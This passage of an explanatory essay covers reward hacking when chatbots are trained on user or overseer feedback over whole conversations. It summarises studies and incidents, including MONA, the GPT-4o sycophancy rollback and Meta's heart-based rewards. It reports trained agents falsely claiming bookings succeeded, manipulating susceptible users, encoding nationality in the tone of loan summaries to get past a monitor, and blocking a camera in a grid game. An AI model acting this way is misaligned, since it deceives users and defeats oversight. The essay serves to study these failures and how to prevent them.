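Suppose a real refund is worth 1 to the customer, store credit 0.6 and an empty promise 0. If she thinks 90% of refund confirmations are true, she will value B, which falsely confirms a refund, at 0.9 and prefer it to A, which honestly offers store credit. She would prefer A only if she thought fewer than 60% of confirmations were true.

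Lang, Foote and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, where the agent looks better to the judge and the judge overestimates it more. They call the opposite problem overjustification, where the agent gives up real value to avoid being underestimated. If the customer doubts that the agent checked the rules, the agent might paste the entire refund policy into the chat, and she would have to read two pages to get the same store credit.

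They prove that when the trajectory fully determines what the judge sees, an agent that looks ideal to the judge but isn't must do at least one of these things, compared with a truly ideal agent that the judge would not rank highest. The result also covers DPO, and it assumes that the judge does not know the agent's policy. A perfectly rational judge who knew exactly how often the agent lies would not be fooled on average, but few customers are in that position.

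A developer who knows what the judge believes can correct for some of this. But a real refund and a false one look identical in the transcript, so the developer can learn only the average of their values from the verdicts, weighted by the 90% chance the customer gives to the refund being real. That average is 0.9, which fits values of 1 for the real refund and 0 for the false one. It also fits values of 0.8 and 1.8, which would make lying the better choice. Showing the judge the payment record would remove this ambiguity. In four small simulated tests, ordinary training never found the best policy, while training that allowed for the judge's beliefs found it three times, one of which Lang, Foote and colleagues attribute to luck.

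### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* how readily a model learns to exploit flawed ratings. They trained Llama 3 8B on conversations with simulated users, who rated each of its messages from 1 to 10. Each conversation's score was the average of these ratings. In each round, they labelled every reply in the top sixteenth of conversations as good and every reply in the bottom sixteenth as bad, so a reply's label depended on the whole conversation. They then trained the model on these replies with KTO, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

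In one setting, users wanted to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and gave low ratings if the agent admitted it. The agent learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of booking. Sometimes it carried on as if nothing had happened.

In another setting, users asked whether to try something risky, such as gambling. The agent learned to leave out the dangers, because simulated users who went ahead had a good time and rated its later messages more highly. This setting comes closest to the false warning in F, since the early advice raised later ratings. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the setup is unrealistic. In the other two settings, the agent learned to encourage harmful habits such as drug use and to agree with extreme political views.

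A model can learn bad behaviour even if only some users reward it. In the conversations about harmful habits, the team varied the share of users who gave high ratings for encouragement. Even when only 2% did, the model learned to encourage those users while treating the rest properly. It could recognise them from notes about their character. When half the users were susceptible and differed from the others only in their favourite colour, the model learned to use that instead. When both groups opened with identical messages, it had to tell them apart during the conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others.

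The attempts to prevent this had mixed results:

- Adding safety examples hardly reduced the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. They did improve the model's scores on public tests of flattery and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was.
- Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training helped in some settings. In the booking task it stopped the lies, but the agent learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to notice.

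All the users were simulated, and these results depend on how the team instructed them. The conversations were also short, lasting one turn in two of the four settings and two turns in the others. The team tried up to ten turns, but training became unstable and the agents were not much more harmful than with shorter conversations. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that a model can exploit flawed ratings, but little evidence that long conversations make this worse.

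### What real users rewarded

In later work at Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*) trained a reward model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's replies users would mark with a heart. Users gave hearts to about one message in a thousand. The researchers then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on a mixture of this reward and rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

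| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 0.72% | baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly, even when the user had not finished. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. This is a credit assignment error, because the user puts the heart on the goodbye but may be grateful for something earlier in the conversation. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

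Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe similar problems with the characters people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users rarely gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question but did to the answer that followed, so a model trained on these reactions preferred long answers to questions. Thumbs-ups also tended to come at the end, when characters often said something flattering. In one version, the reward model's approval rose above 70% of comparisons while people used the product less. The team now uses predicted reactions only to help select training examples, and not as a direct reward in RL. (The company's goal was engagement, so even the successful versions do not show that users were better off.)

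*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes predicting several user behaviours over several periods instead of one reaction. A farewell that gets a good reaction from users but makes them less likely to return could then produce two conflicting predictions.

The most worrying evidence from real users comes from an observational study rather than a training experiment. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, looking for ones that risked distorting users' beliefs or leading them to act against their own values, for example by confirming that someone was persecuting them. Fewer than one in a thousand carried a severe risk. But conversations with greater risk received higher approval ratings, so training on those ratings could reinforce what makes such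 conversations risky.

### Can ratings of single replies teach the same things?

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. The updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models by rating their responses to prompts, and this update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. OpenAI's early assessment is that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

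Tests before the release mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process, and it released the update because of the users' reactions.

The episode is therefore poor evidence against judging whole conversations, because OpenAI rated single responses in training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically that training can increase sycophancy even without long conversations, as long as replies that agree with the user earn a higher average reward than replies that don't. Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake 40% of the time, and judges' bias gives agreement an extra reward of 0.1. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy under the usual objective multiplies the odds of agreeing by e, which raises the rate of agreement to 64%.

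A lie about a refund can also earn a high rating when raters judge a single reply, if they can't check it. Feedback on a whole conversation also rewards earlier replies that set up a later result, as the false warning does in F. There is much less evidence of this setting up in language models than of flattery, and some of the clearest evidence comes from a team that was trying to prevent it.

### MONA: reward the forecast, not the result

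Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call such behaviour multi-step reward hacking. An agent does it when it earns a high reward through a bad strategy that needs at least two steps. Their remedy is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary RL chooses a turn for its own reward plus all the rewards that follow. MONA replaces those later rewards with an overseer's forecast of how useful the turn will be:

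$$\text{Ordinary RL: } \max_y\; r(x_h,y) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>h} r(x_j,y_j)\Big] \qquad\quad \text{MONA: } \max_y\; r(x_h,y) + r^{A}(x_h,y)$$

The forecast r^A must not depend on what happens after the turn. In the refund example, an overseer can foresee that checking the rules will help, so the agent still learns to do it. The overseer would see no use in the false warning, and the high rating it later earns does not affect the reward for turn one.

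Experiments on three tasks, two of them with Gemini 1.5 Flash, compared MONA with ordinary RL. Both methods used the same rewards for each step and differed only in their training horizon.

In the programming task, the model first wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. It earned rewards for correct tests and for a program that passed them. Ordinary RL taught it to write tests that were correct but so simple that a bad program could pass them. With MONA, the measured reward was lower, but the programs did better on a separate set of thorough tests. The starting point was artificial, because the team had told the model to start as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

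In the second task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten version alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while the applicant's finances did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Ordinary RL taught the model to convey it through the tone of the rewritten version instead. In one example, the model described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. Its performance dropped sharply when the researchers swapped the nationalities, which showed that its decisions depended on them. The MONA agent scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and the swap did not affect its performance.

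The monitor may not have caused the concealment. In one experiment, the team accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still hid nationality in the tone. The researchers think the model already tended to avoid mentioning it before training.

The third task was a simple grid game in which the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. The agent trained with ordinary RL learned to block the camera and push in both boxes, while the agent trained with MONA pushed in one.

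MONA has no effect on tricks that work in a single step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent still has an incentive to influence the overseer's approval of the current turn, so training can still reward flattery. It also rewards a false confirmation in the last turn if the overseer can't see the payment record.

The forecast also has to be made without observing what the agent's action leads to. In the loan task, the MONA paper tried scoring each summary by having a frozen copy of the model make the decision. The agent learned to influence the copy through the summary's tone, and nationality affected the decisions again. REFUEL and CollabLLM also score a turn by what follows it, so they preserve the incentive to influence later turns, which MONA is meant to remove.

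### What MONA gives up

An agent trained with MONA cannot learn a good plan from its success if the overseer doesn't recognise the plan as good. Suppose this kettle has a two-year guarantee that the overseer doesn't know about. She would think it a waste of time to ask what is wrong with the kettle, since the 30 days are over. Ordinary RL could teach the agent to ask, because the question often leads to a full refund, whereas MONA would discourage it. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's famous move 37 against Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a mistake. They say such a move would be hard, if not impossible, to learn with MONA.

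Good forecasts may also be hard to produce automatically. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) returned to the grid game and replaced the perfect forecasts with a trained model's. Agents trained with ordinary RL had cheated in 91.5% of games, while those trained using MONA with perfect forecasts had never cheated. The best version with learned forecasts didn't cheat either, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with perfect forecasts. These were small pilot runs, and more training might help.

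A developer can choose an intermediate horizon by counting the real rewards of the next few steps and using a forecast for everything after that. In the grid game, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well when forecasts were poor, but it cheated again when the horizon was too long. Even with very noisy forecasts, it performed well without cheating at some intermediate horizon.

### How far ahead should training look?

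The case for looking further ahead is that training for short-term approval is itself a cause of bad behaviour. In its first statement on GPT-4o, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Rating single replies also undervalues clarifying questions and other turns whose benefits come later.

Even at the end of a conversation, it can be too early to rate a chatbot's advice, because the user hasn't yet seen its results. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise simulated shoppers, who couldn't see all the products' features. With ratings given at the end of the chat, satisfaction rose during training while the shoppers' real benefit fell below zero, meaning they would have done better to buy nothing. One chatbot claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution a customer wanted, when none did. When the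 researchers instead showed the judge a simulation of what happened after the purchase before asking for a rating, both satisfaction and real benefit rose. In a separate study with people, this training also improved participants' choices and their satisfaction.

For the shop, this would mean asking the customer for her rating after the refund should have arrived. Conversation B would then lose, but F would still win, because she would be pleased to have got more than the agent had led her to expect. For F to lose, she would have to learn what the rules had entitled her to from the start.

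The case for a shorter horizon is that every extra turn gives the agent another chance to influence the verdict and gives the judge a longer record to search for tricks. Farquhar and colleagues regard their experiment with the frozen copy as an example of what can go wrong when feedback depends on outcomes. They prefer to base rewards on forecasts and deal with flattery by other means, such as giving overseers better tools. In 2025 they did not recommend MONA for existing systems, because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. They expect the case for MONA to strengthen as agents learn strategies that people can't understand.

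The choice depends largely on whether the agent can influence the final measure. Long-horizon training is safer with payment records than with ratings, because the agent can influence a customer's mood over four turns but its wording can't change whether the bank received a payment. Even a measure the agent can't influence may leave out something important. The loan decisions, for example, had fixed correct answers, but the agent found them in a way that nobody wanted.

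A shop could train the agent on the payment record for the whole conversation and have an overseer judge each message for honesty and tone as the agent sends it. If the record counted only wrong payments, it would not show when the false warning made customers give up before claiming their credit. The overseer would therefore need to know the refund rules well enough to recognise the warning as false.
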